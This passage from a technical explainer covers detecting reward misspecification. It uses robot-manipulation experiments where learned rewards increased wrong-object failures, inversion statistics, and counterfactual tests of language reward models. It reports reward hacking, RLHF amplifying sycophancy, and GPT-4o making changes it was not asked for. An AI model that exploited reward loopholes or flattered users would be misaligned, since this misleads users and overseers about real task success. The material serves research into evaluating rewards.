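Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean reward exceeds the mean reward across all runs. The corrected version affects this only by raising or lowering the overall mean. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs.

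For the drawer, the overall mean of 0.32 implies that the other failures averaged about 0.18. Suppose that every run scores exactly its group's average and that β = 1:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 23.1% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 58.5% |

In this simplified version, every success outscores every wrong-drawer run, so no pairing of the two can show an inversion. The share of wrong-drawer runs still grows by more than four percentage points.

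*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the same formula to compare two samples. It concludes that a reward is reliable and doesn't lead to reward hacking when it ranks the two correctly. This is true of how common the two are relative to each other. In the table, the number of wrong-drawer runs per 100 successes fell from 82 before training to 79 afterwards. But wrong-drawer runs and successes both became more common because the other failures became rarer, and a comparison of two runs leaves those failures out.

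Stronger optimisation makes the highest scores matter more than the averages. Suppose that ordinary runs always score 0.5, while runs with an unwanted behaviour score 0.3 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise. These runs average 0.37, so weak optimisation makes the behaviour rarer. At β = 0.1, however, the few runs that score 1 make the behaviour about 15 times more common, relative to ordinary runs, than before optimisation.

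Luo and colleagues froze the drawer policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs that determine its movements. They saw strong optimisation cause a takeover in this setup. In two training runs with the GRPO algorithm, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other. Successes fell to 4 in both.

Training a whole neural network can also produce new behaviour, which the formula can't predict because it only changes how often existing runs occur. For the first drawer policy, Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial runs to match the measured gain in reward. This predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, but the average rise across eight training runs was 10.2 points. For a control reward, starting from the second policy, the formula predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points. The formula is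 better at predicting the direction of a change than its size.

### Stacking cubes: when successes are the competition

In the second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, is either blue or a similar red. Stacking the decoy instead is a wrong-object failure.

The initial policy mostly chooses a cube by its position. Swapping the two cubes largely swaps which one it stacks. If training makes the policy prefer one position, it stacks the cube in the other position in fewer runs, so stacking the decoy competes directly with stacking the target. In this case the rule compares the wrong-object failures with the successes, not with all runs.

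Robometer's average scores depended on both the cube and its position:

| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Similar red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

When the target is in the first position, the robot can score 0.55 by stacking it or 0.67 by stacking the decoy. The decoy's higher score is an inversion, with a margin of +0.12. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would become more common, and these stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent. Training on true success eliminated them.

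With the cubes swapped, stacking the target earns 0.73 and stacking the decoy earns 0.52. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would not increase, and they fell from 18 percent to zero. A tester who had compared the decoy's 0.52 with the average of all runs, 0.34, would have wrongly predicted an increase.

The table also shows why the correction must be something the agent could have done, one of the premises behind an inversion. The robot can't repaint cubes, so its real alternative is to reach for the other position. If a tester instead "corrected" the 0.67 run by painting the decoy as the target, the score would rise to about 0.73 and the inversion would disappear, because the target scores higher than the decoy in either position.

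A third experiment kept the target in the first position but alternated between the similar red decoy and the blue one. With the red decoy alone, the rule would again predict growth. However, the policy chooses the same position for both colours, and stacking the blue decoy from the second position scored only 0.17. Averaged over both colours, decoy stacks scored about 0.45 and target stacks 0.67, so Luo and colleagues predicted no growth. Wrong-object stacks disappeared with both decoys.

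### Checking a reward before training

The rule needs only runs of the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check:

1. Run the initial policy on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the runs with the proposed reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the runs they compete with.

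The check took 120 to 512 runs in the studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, people can label the runs by watching videos. The table shows the check's results for the unmodified rewards.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Competing runs' score | Prediction | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Growth (made after training) | 14% → 25% |
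| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Growth | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Growth (made after training) | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | Growth | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No growth | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, two decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No growth | 18% → 0% |

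The published recipe penalises the robot for each step, adds Robometer's progress estimate and ends the run when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. RoboReward-8B gave successes an average of 0.95 too, so a direct comparison would have shown a tie.

The check was right in all nine studies, including two of a repaired reward, judged by whether the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than rewarding true completion or success did. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training, so they couldn't have fitted the rule to those results. The central drawer case is one of the other two. The nine studies are closely related, since they cover only two tasks and eight of them use some form of Robometer.

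The check also depends on choosing the right competing runs. In stacking, a tester can choose them before training by swapping the cubes and seeing whether the policy still reaches for the same position. If a policy's habits are less obvious, it may be much harder to tell which runs will replace which.

### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

Training more gently doesn't solve the problem. With the second drawer policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20 and 3.8 after 40. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reward itself has to change.

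Their repair edits the images given to the reward model. After each run, they restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, move every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and render the images again. The robot and the named object stay as they were in each frame. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction. If a run opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so the run no longer looks like progress.

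On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still scored 0.61. Three training runs raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. Wrong-object stacks disappeared in the stacking setup where they had grown to 69 percent, and success there rose from 19 to 82 percent.

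Rendering the images a second time might have changed the scores by itself, so Luo and colleagues rendered the final states again without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures still grew, from 72 to 133 of 512 drawer runs and from 26 to between 47 and 91 of 128 stacking runs. The difference therefore came from putting the objects back.

They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. This failed because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful drawer runs had nudged another drawer. Training on this rule reduced the successes to 25.

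The repair can remove evidence of damage, a drawback that these tasks don't test. If a robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the edited images still show the glass standing. Where such damage matters, the reward needs a separate term for it.

### Trials on a real robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm without further training. They carried out 120 trials of the initial policy and 120 for each reward, divided equally among three training runs.

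| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the repaired reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Policies trained on Robometer had 14.2 points more wrong-object failures than those trained on true completion, with a 95 percent interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The direction of the difference is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. The trials of the repaired reward took place after the others, so the comparison with that reward is slightly weaker.

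On videos of the initial policy's trials, the average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all runs. Wrong-object failures and successes had nearly tied in the simulator, but here the scores were clearly inverted, although there were only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes. In both settings, wrong-object failures scored above the average for all runs, a warning that training could make them more common.

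The robot trials cover only the drawer task, and most of the simulated results come from three to eight training runs per reward. The experiments also do not show how well the check works for faults nobody has thought to label.

### A second comparison for each corrected pair

Low prediction error doesn't guarantee low regret after training either, a finding Luo and colleagues cite from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025). For example, suppose a reward model is correct except that it gives 1 instead of 0 to a worthless behaviour found in one run in a thousand. Its average error is 0.001, but if no other run scores as high, a learner that optimises thoroughly will produce only the worthless behaviour.

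A tester should therefore compare the undesirable run both with its corrected version and with the runs it could replace. For the second comparison, the tester samples runs from the policy that training will start from, scores them with the same reward function and averages the scores. Unless the policy tends to do something like choose cubes by position, all of its runs are a sensible comparison group.

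The earlier car earned +3 for crashing and +4 for stopping just in time, so the pair showed no inversion. Suppose the initial policy stays parked in 90 percent of runs, which earns 0, crashes in 5 percent, and stops in time in 5 percent. Its average return is 0.35. A crash earns far more than that, so training will at first produce more crashes along with more good drives.

The average score rises as training replaces the worst runs, so a behaviour that starts above average may later fall below it. The policy may also develop behaviour that was absent from the first sample. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with fresh runs during training, with the unwanted behaviour counted separately from the success rate.

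## Running the test on many pairs

A single inversion shows that a reward function ranks one pair wrongly, but not how often it makes that kind of mistake. To measure this, the tester repeats the comparison on many runs and reports the margins and the inversion rate, which is the share of pairs in which the worse version scores higher.

### Sampling and counting

An inversion rate is meaningful only if the tester can say which set of cases it describes. Suppose a log holds 500 drives in which a car tailgates. Testing the ten most alarming ones may find a fault quickly, but their inversion rate is a poor estimate of the rate for the other 490. A random sample of 100 gives an estimate for the whole log. If there are several unwanted behaviours, each needs its own sample and rate, because a combined rate depends on how many pairs of each kind the tester included.

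A pair is eligible if only the worse version contains the behaviour and the corrected version is feasible, preferred and otherwise the same. Some sampled runs won't produce an eligible pair, and the tester should report how many. For example, of 100 drives, 12 might have no feasible correction and the judges might disagree about another 8, which leaves 80 pairs. In spoiled pairs, where the tester adds the fault to a run, the original must be free of that fault. If a car already tailgates and the penalty applies once per drive, adding more tailgating doesn't change the penalty, so the pair can't test it.

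The tester also needs a rule for counting ties. If 4 of the 80 pairs are inversions and 6 are ties, the failure rate is 5 percent when only inversions count as failures and 12.5 percent when ties count too. In their audit of search agents, Liu and colleagues cautiously count ties against the reward. Reporting both numbers is more informative, because ties often come from a missing attribute and inversions from rewarding the wrong thing. Computers round decimals, so the tester should also set a tiny margin within which two returns count as equal.

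### Equal rates, different severity

The inversion rate ignores the size of the margins. To compare margins between reward functions, the tester has to put them on a common scale, for instance by dividing each one by the difference in return between an ordinary successful run and doing nothing. A margin of 1 then means that the unwanted behaviour adds as much reward as doing the whole job. Here are two invented reward functions, each tested on 40 pairs, with a scaled margin of −0.20 for every pair that isn't inverted:

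| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion rate | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Inverted margins | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.50, 1.20, 2.00 |
| Median margin | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Mean margin | −0.18 | −0.08 |

Under reward B, two of the runs gain more from misbehaving than an ordinary run gains from finishing the task. Under reward A, the gains are so small that a learner might never exploit them, although one that optimises thoroughly still could. The median and mean margins are negative for both functions, so neither reveals these gains. The mean can even mislead. Liu and colleagues found a reward with a better mean margin but more inversions than a simpler one. It is best to plot all the margins, or at least list the inverted ones, and then look for something the inverted pairs have in common, such as rain or a particular junction.

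### Pairs that share a starting point

Testers often make several pairs from one start state or, for a language model, from one prompt. These pairs tend to agree with one another. If a racing boat starts beside a lagoon where circling pays, all five pairs from that start will probably show an inversion, and the last four add little information. With m pairs in each group and a correlation of ρ between pairs in the same group, N pairs are worth about

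N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 100 pairs in groups of five, that is 33 if ρ is 0.5 and only 20 if ρ is 1.

The remedy is to resample whole groups, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Put all pairs with the same start state or prompt into one group.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Each time a group comes up, include all its pairs.
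3. Calculate the inversion rate and the mean margin of this new sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

Suppose there are 20 start states with five pairs each, and all five pairs are inverted in two of them. The inversion rate is 10 percent. Resampling single pairs gives a range of about 5 to 16 percent, while resampling whole groups of five gives 0 to 25 percent. The wider range reflects the uncertainty better, but it is still rough with so few groups. For example, it includes zero, which can't be the true rate because two of the start states showed inversions.

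A group can be larger than it looks, because the same question may appear in two datasets with different punctuation, and both copies belong in one group.

### When no inversion turns up

If none of the pairs is inverted, every resample also has a rate of zero, and the bootstrap gives a range from 0 to 0. This doesn't mean that the reward function is free of faults. Suppose that a share p of all start states would show an inversion. The probability of missing them all in n independent start states is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is still 5 percent is:

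p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n start states produces an inversion, the exact one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the inversion rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 60, the bound is 4.9 percent, so the tester can rule out a rate above that at 95 percent confidence, but not a rate of 3 percent.

| Independent groups, no inversions | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

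Here n is the number of groups, not the number of pairs. If 300 pairs come from 60 start states, n is 60 and the bound is still 4.9 percent. The bound also applies only to the behaviours and situations from which the tester sampled, so 3,000 clean pairs about tailgating do not test the lane-change penalty.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A tester can also ask how well a reward function ranks runs that aren't corrections of one another. Muslimani and colleagues introduced a summary for this in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares people's ranking with the ranking by return, using a standard measure of agreement called Kendall's tau-b:

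σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in people's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues work through Knox's example of the car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise:

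| Behaviour | People's rank | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 1 | 10 |
| Staying parked | 2 | 0 |
| Arriving nine times in ten, otherwise crashing | 3 | 4 |
| Certain crash | 4 | −50 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The reward function orders five pairs as people do but wrongly ranks the risky car above the parked one, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If a crash returned −90, the risky car would average 0 and tie with the parked one, and σ would rise to 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. At −100, all six pairs would be in the right order and σ would be 1.

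Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the coefficient. In endless runs, adding a constant to every reward does not change it either, and neither does potential-based shaping if both members of each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

For corrected pairs the formula becomes very simple. People prefer one version in every eligible pair, so Y₀ is 0, and without ties in the returns:

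σ = 1 − 2 × inversion rate

An inversion rate of 10 percent is therefore a coefficient of 0.8.

### How well it works in practice

Muslimani and colleagues first tested the coefficient with eleven practitioners, who chose between two ready-made reward functions for a small grid world. The agent's goal is to eat as often as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. When they also saw each function's coefficient, this rose to 93 percent, and their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. The setting favoured the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the same performance measure later used to judge the agents.

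The Lunar Lander study of 2026 was a harder trial, because participants had to set the weights themselves. Some of them saw this coefficient as a summary number. Their rate of landings on the pad was 63 percent, compared with 20 percent for the others. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the standard errors are 18 and 20 points, so its size is very uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient reported 30 percent less workload, but their tuning took almost as long, with an average of 44 weight changes instead of 50.

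Muslimani and colleagues then let a program find the weights from 148 pairs of landings that the expert, one of the researchers, had compared. The coefficient jumps whenever a pair changes order, which makes it hard to optimise directly, so they used a smooth substitute:

average of y · tanh(α[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])

Here y is 1 if the expert preferred τ₁ and −1 if the expert preferred τ₂. Tanh turns large differences into values close to 1 or −1, and as α grows, the average approaches the coefficient. The learned weights produced landings on the pad in 70 percent of runs, which was about as good as the result from weights people had tuned with the coefficient's help. The task's standard reward, which has the same eight terms, reached 100 percent, so 148 comparisons weren't enough to find weights that good.

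In a car-racing game, the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to be of much use. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten reward functions per round and used the coefficient to choose five of them for training. A second model compared the trained agents in pairs, using driving data and video, and the next round's coefficient was calculated from its preferences. Afterwards, they pooled 400 of these preferences and tested whether a coefficient based on some of them could predict which of two trained agents the second model would prefer. It needed around 100 preferences to do comfortably better than guessing. Each experiment had collected only ten per round over at most four rounds, so they concluded that the selection step had probably not helped much.

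Even the figure of 100 may be too low, since the preferences to be predicted included those that the coefficient was based on. The judge was also a model, which agreed with human players 74 percent of the time, while the players agreed with one another 79 percent of the time. Because their clips varied in length, Ma and colleagues compared the average reward per step instead of the return, and the circling car showed that such averages can hide an inversion.

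### Broad rankings and minimal pairs

The two kinds of comparison reveal different faults. For a broad ranking, Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ as much as possible, such as runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. Such a ranking can include both the crash and the parked car, which can reveal that progress outweighs safety in the reward. Comparing the crash with its minimal correction, stopping just in time, did not reveal this fault.

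However, a broad ranking gives every pair the same weight, so it can hide an error in the pair that matters most. Twelve runs make 66 pairs. If the reward function swaps only the best two runs, the coefficient is still (65 − 1)/66 = 0.97. But a learner looks for the highest return, so it will prefer the run that should have come second, and that run may contain the loophole. A corrected pair tests the reward function on exactly this kind of close comparison. A low coefficient also doesn't show which term to change.

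In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use pairs of imagined totals, such as few critical Covid cases under a long, strict lockdown against more cases under lighter rules. Each pair differs in at most two measured outcomes, which they suspect makes it easier to judge. This tests how the reward function trades one outcome against another without producing the runs. Many of the imagined runs may be physically impossible, so an inversion among them doesn't yet show that an agent could exploit it.

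Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nevertheless use a broad ranking to evaluate the finished rewards, computing the coefficient over 500 real trajectories with the same start state. A tester could likewise use a broad ranking to check the overall priorities, and corrected pairs to check each behaviour that people have reason to worry about. Reporting the results separately makes them easier to interpret.

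### How many pairs are enough

One inverted pair is enough to prove a fault. To look for a fault that affects only some situations, the tester can use the zero-inversion formula to calculate how many start states to test. If 5 percent of start states would show an inversion, testing 59 independent start states gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only 1 percent would, the tester needs 299 for the same chance.

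An overall ranking may need fewer runs. In the eating-and-drinking grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. That world is tiny and has simple rewards, and Gran Turismo needed more trajectories. In both cases, a sample large enough for a good overall ranking may still miss a rare loophole.

Adding more runs of the same kind eventually stops helping. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, 2023) learned reward functions from ranked runs and measured how well those functions ranked runs in new situations. Accuracy stopped improving at 128 runs for weighted-sum rewards and at 1,024 for neural networks, because further runs from the same source added no new information about those situations. A tester whose results have levelled off should therefore look for different starting points and behaviours before collecting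 more of the same.

### Minimal test sets for linear rewards

For some reward functions, a few well-chosen pairs can replace a large sample. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest test of whether an agent's reward function is aligned with a person's. They call the agent's reward function aligned if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the person's.

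Their method requires a linear reward, a weighted sum of known features. As in Shi and Knox's method, each preference limits the weights, but some limits follow from others. Suppose a driving reward subtracts b for each hard brake and m for each minute, and people have judged four pairs:

| The better drive has | Condition on the weights | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One minute less | m > 0 | Yes |
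| Two fewer hard brakes, but one minute more | 2b > m | Yes |
| One hard brake less | b > 0 | No, follows from the first two |
| Three fewer hard brakes and two minutes less | 3b + 2m > 0 | No, follows from the first two |

Any linear reward that passes the first two pairs must pass the others. Brown and colleagues remove redundant pairs like these with linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints. In a grid world where the agent should reach a goal on an island without entering the water, two pairs remain. One checks that the reward function scores going to the goal above wandering across more land, and the other that it scores land above water. Brown and colleagues prove that any agent that passes both is aligned, provided the agent maximises its reward perfectly and the reward is linear in features that the agent and the person share.

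The proof requires the reward to be linear. Suppose that b and m are both 1, but the designer has capped the total penalty for hard braking at 5 per drive. On drives with few hard brakes, the function passes all four pairs. But consider one drive with 20 hard brakes and another that has 18 and takes a minute longer. The second is better by people's standards, but the function scores it lower, because both drives lose 5 points for braking and the second loses one more for time. If the reward were linear, passing the second pair in the table would have ruled out this inversion.

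An unknown feature causes the same problem. If the reward also increases with overtaking, and both drives in every test pair overtake equally often, the effect cancels out and the test can't detect it.

Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption, but note that the features can be complicated, even the output of a neural network, as long as the last step is a weighted sum. In a driving simulation, they derived tests from the preferences of a simulated person. One test with perfect accuracy needed only six of the 100 preferences, and collecting more than 50 brought little improvement. In a pilot study, a test derived from real people's preferences was 72 percent accurate.

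Even a valid guarantee covers only the best policies, so the reward function may still rank poor behaviours wrongly. Muslimani and colleagues note that this matters when an agent learns while deployed.

### Testing the reasons behind a score

Several reward functions can agree on every recorded run and still differ elsewhere. Mahmud and colleagues imagine a car that learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. No dog appears alone in the records, so they fit both a reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs and a reward for stopping only when the two appear together. Ranking the recorded runs can't distinguish these rewards, but only the first makes the car stop for a stray dog.

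In their tests, the tester asks the program to "explain the reward at state s". The program answers with the reward and a number for each feature that measures how much that feature contributes. If a state contains a person and a dog, the tester can see from a low number for "dog" that the car may not stop for a dog alone. If the tester rejects an explanation, the program offers one from another reward function that fits the data. The tester chooses the one closer to the correct reasoning, and the program learns from the choice. Accuracy reached its maximum after 64 such comparisons for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

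The kind of explanation affects how well the learned reward works. On a simulated version of the dog problem, the best possible average reward was −2.00, and a reward learned from rankings alone led to −4.19. Adding feedback on gradients, which measure how the reward changes as each feature increases, improved this to −2.01. With saliency maps, which drop the gradients' plus and minus signs, the average fell to −15.6. The maps show that the dog matters, but not whether stopping for it is good or bad.

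The method needs a tester who knows which features ought to matter, and each explanation describes the reward function only around one state. Testers can still use the explanations to decide which pairs to add. For example, a tester who finds the low number for "dog" suspicious can remove the person from the scene and compare the returns for driving on and for stopping.

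## Reward models for language: testing with rewritten answers

When a language model answers a question, the trajectory is the prompt and the answer, and the reward is usually a single score that a reward model gives to the finished text. The return is that score, with no steps to add up, no discount factor and no time limit, so the difficult part of the test is editing the answer.

A reward model's score has no natural unit. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, using the same σ formula as for clips of behaviour, which is applied to the difference between the two scores. Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt doesn't change that difference, so a tester should compare only answers to the same prompt. A gap of 1 means that 73 percent of people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 0.1 means that 52 percent are.

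### Fault pairs and neutral pairs

In a fault pair, the tester corrects a fault in the answer, such as a false date, and the score should rise. In a neutral pair, the tester changes only a feature that shouldn't matter, such as length, bullet points or a compliment to the user, and the score should stay the same. A tie is therefore a failure only in a fault pair. In neutral pairs, the tester checks for both rises and falls in the score, because a penalty for bullet points is as arbitrary as a bonus.

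Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, state the requirement for neutral pairs formally. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the feature had value z. Pairs that differ only in length are hard to write, because cutting an answer to half its length usually removes information, so the shorter version may deserve a lower score. Wang and colleagues avoid writing such pairs by training the reward model to give answers of every length a similar distribution of scores. This condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because a reward model could meet it by favouring long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

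Flattery can be easier to isolate. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right" before the preferred answer with 80 percent probability, and otherwise before the rejected one. A tester can check whether a reward model has learned to favour the phrase by deleting it and scoring the answer again.

### A wrong date in a fluent answer

Suppose a user asks when people first landed on the Moon, and the answer is: "Certainly! The first crewed Moon landing, a defining moment of the twentieth century, took place on 20 July 1968." The answer reads well, but the landing was in 1969. The smallest correction changes one digit. The tester also writes plain versions without "Certainly!" and the aside. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

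| Style | Wrong year | Right year | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.1 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| Plain | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

Each row is a fault pair. The fluent row shows an inversion, but the gap is so small that the reward model is probably insensitive to the year here rather than biased towards the wrong one. Repeating the edit with other questions and wrong dates would show whether the margin is consistently positive or varies around zero. In the plain row, the right year earns a higher score, so the reward model can distinguish the two dates in at least some answers.

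Each column is a neutral pair if people agree that the greeting and the aside add nothing. These additions raise the score by 1.5 in the wrong answer and 1.0 in the right one, while correcting the year raises it by at most 0.4. A language model trained on these scores would therefore gain more from adding such phrases than from getting its facts right.

Now suppose the tester asks a language model to correct the year, and the model returns the plain version with the right year. The margin is 3.1 − 2.0 = +1.1. The corrected year accounts for only 0.1 of this and the lost decoration for the other 1.0, so the inversion looks more serious than it is.

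### Unrequested changes

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) document this problem with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They told it to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, but it also corrected spelling mistakes. If the text was a question, it often answered the question instead of rewriting it. When they asked it to make a film review start with a vowel, it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". After they asked it to undo the change, the review began with "My ex-girlfriend".

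Rewrites can also go wrong when the attribute doesn't fit the text. One text, a question about whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square, had no clear sentiment. After two rewrites it contained "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues therefore read samples of the rewrites and use only datasets where the attribute makes sense for every text.

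Comparing existing answers with and without the attribute avoids rewriting but is even less reliable. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more spelling mistakes, the difference in average score reflects both sentiment and spelling.

### RATE: rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues accept that rewriting leaves traces and make sure that both versions have them:

1. Ask a language model to rewrite the answer so that the attribute is reversed.
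2. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the attribute is restored.
3. Score the two rewrites and compare them, leaving out the original.

Let w = 1 mean that a text has the attribute and w = 0 that it doesn't, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of the answer y with the value w. Leaving out the prompt, the estimate for one answer is:

- if the original has the attribute: δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
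- if it doesn't: δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Each line subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it, so δ is the margin when the attribute is an unwanted behaviour. Averaging δ over the answers that originally had the attribute gives the attribute's effect in such answers. The average over the other answers can be quite different, so Reber and colleagues report both, along with the average over all answers.

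One example is a film review that starts with a vowel and has deliberate spelling mistakes. The reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite, which starts with a vowel again, also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

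The method rests on two assumptions:

- The unrequested changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes.
- The reward is a sum, R = R₁(w, z) + R₂(ξ), where ξ stands for everything that rewriting may change by accident and z for everything else in the text apart from the attribute.

Under these assumptions, the expected value of δ is

R₁(1, z) + E[R₂(ξ)] − R₁(0, z) − E[R₂(ξ)] = R₁(1, z) − R₁(0, z)

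The terms for the accidental changes cancel, leaving only the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the averages are then unbiased and approach the true effect as the sample grows, provided the rewards are bounded and the answers are independent samples. They stress that the theorem only shows the approach can work.

The Moon example violates the second assumption. Suppose the language model again returns the plain answer with the right year, which scores 2.0, and then restores the wrong year, which lowers the score to 1.6. The double rewrite produces a margin of −0.4, so the test passes. But the margin for the fluent answer was +0.1, because the value of the right year depends on the style in these scores. The double rewrite misses the fault because it compares two plain answers, and the fault doesn't appear in that style.

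The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds a friendly greeting whenever it makes a text more positive, but not when it makes one more negative. Errors can also build up over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite polishes the text slightly and adds c to its score, δ is too high by c for answers that originally had the attribute and too low by c for the rest. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size, but not in the average for each group.

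Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average. The two rewrites of an answer may still differ in unintended ways, so the sign of a single δ is weak evidence. RATE is therefore better for estimating a mean margin than for counting inversions. To show that one pair is inverted, a tester needs an edit made by hand or by a simple rule.

### How well double rewriting works

Reber and colleagues tested the method by estimating how starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, an effect that should be close to zero. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel, and scored the reviews with a reward model called FsfairX. As they misspelled more words, the estimates became more negative both when they compared reviews without rewriting them and when they used a single rewrite. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

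Another test replaced the reward model with a program that detects positive sentiment, which should ignore length. The researchers varied the mix of about 9,000 film reviews until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones were short. Estimates of length's effect from unedited reviews followed this artificial pattern. Estimates from single rewrites were near zero but drifted downwards as the pattern strengthened, while those from double rewrites stayed stable.

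Reber and colleagues then examined several reward models in ordinary use. Comparing unedited answers gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. They conclude that much of the "length bias" in reward models may come from how people measure it. One of the models was designed to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including length bias. By their estimate, it improved less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

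Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about 60 dollars, but somebody still has to judge whether the rewrites changed the right thing. Reber and colleagues also point out that an effect on the score doesn't show how a language model trained on that score will behave.

### DynaCF: edits by rule

Fixed rules make fewer unexpected changes to an answer than a language model does. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build neutral pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two answers. The rules remove headings and bullet points, delete repetition, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and shorten the preferred answer if it is much longer than the rejected one. For mathematics and code, stricter rules leave equations and working code unchanged.

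Each pair has a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Only the preferred answer changes, and its k-th edited version is yₖ. The calculation uses the lead of the preferred answer, which is the preferred score minus the rejected one and so has the opposite sign to the margin in the earlier sections:

- original lead: m = R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)
- lead after the edit: mₖ = R(yₖ) − R(y⁻)
- margin change: Δₖ = |m − mₖ|
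- preference flip: Fₖ = 1 if mₖ < 0, and 0 otherwise

The rejected answer's score cancels out, so the margin change is |R(y⁺) − R(yₖ)|. For example, if the preferred answer scores 2.0, the rejected one 1.2, and the preferred one without its headings 1.0, the margin change is 1.0 and the preference flips. A tester who uses the formula for F should also check that m was positive, since F is 1 even if the reward model already ranked the original pair wrongly. To compare reward models, the tester can divide each model's margin change by the spread of its scores.

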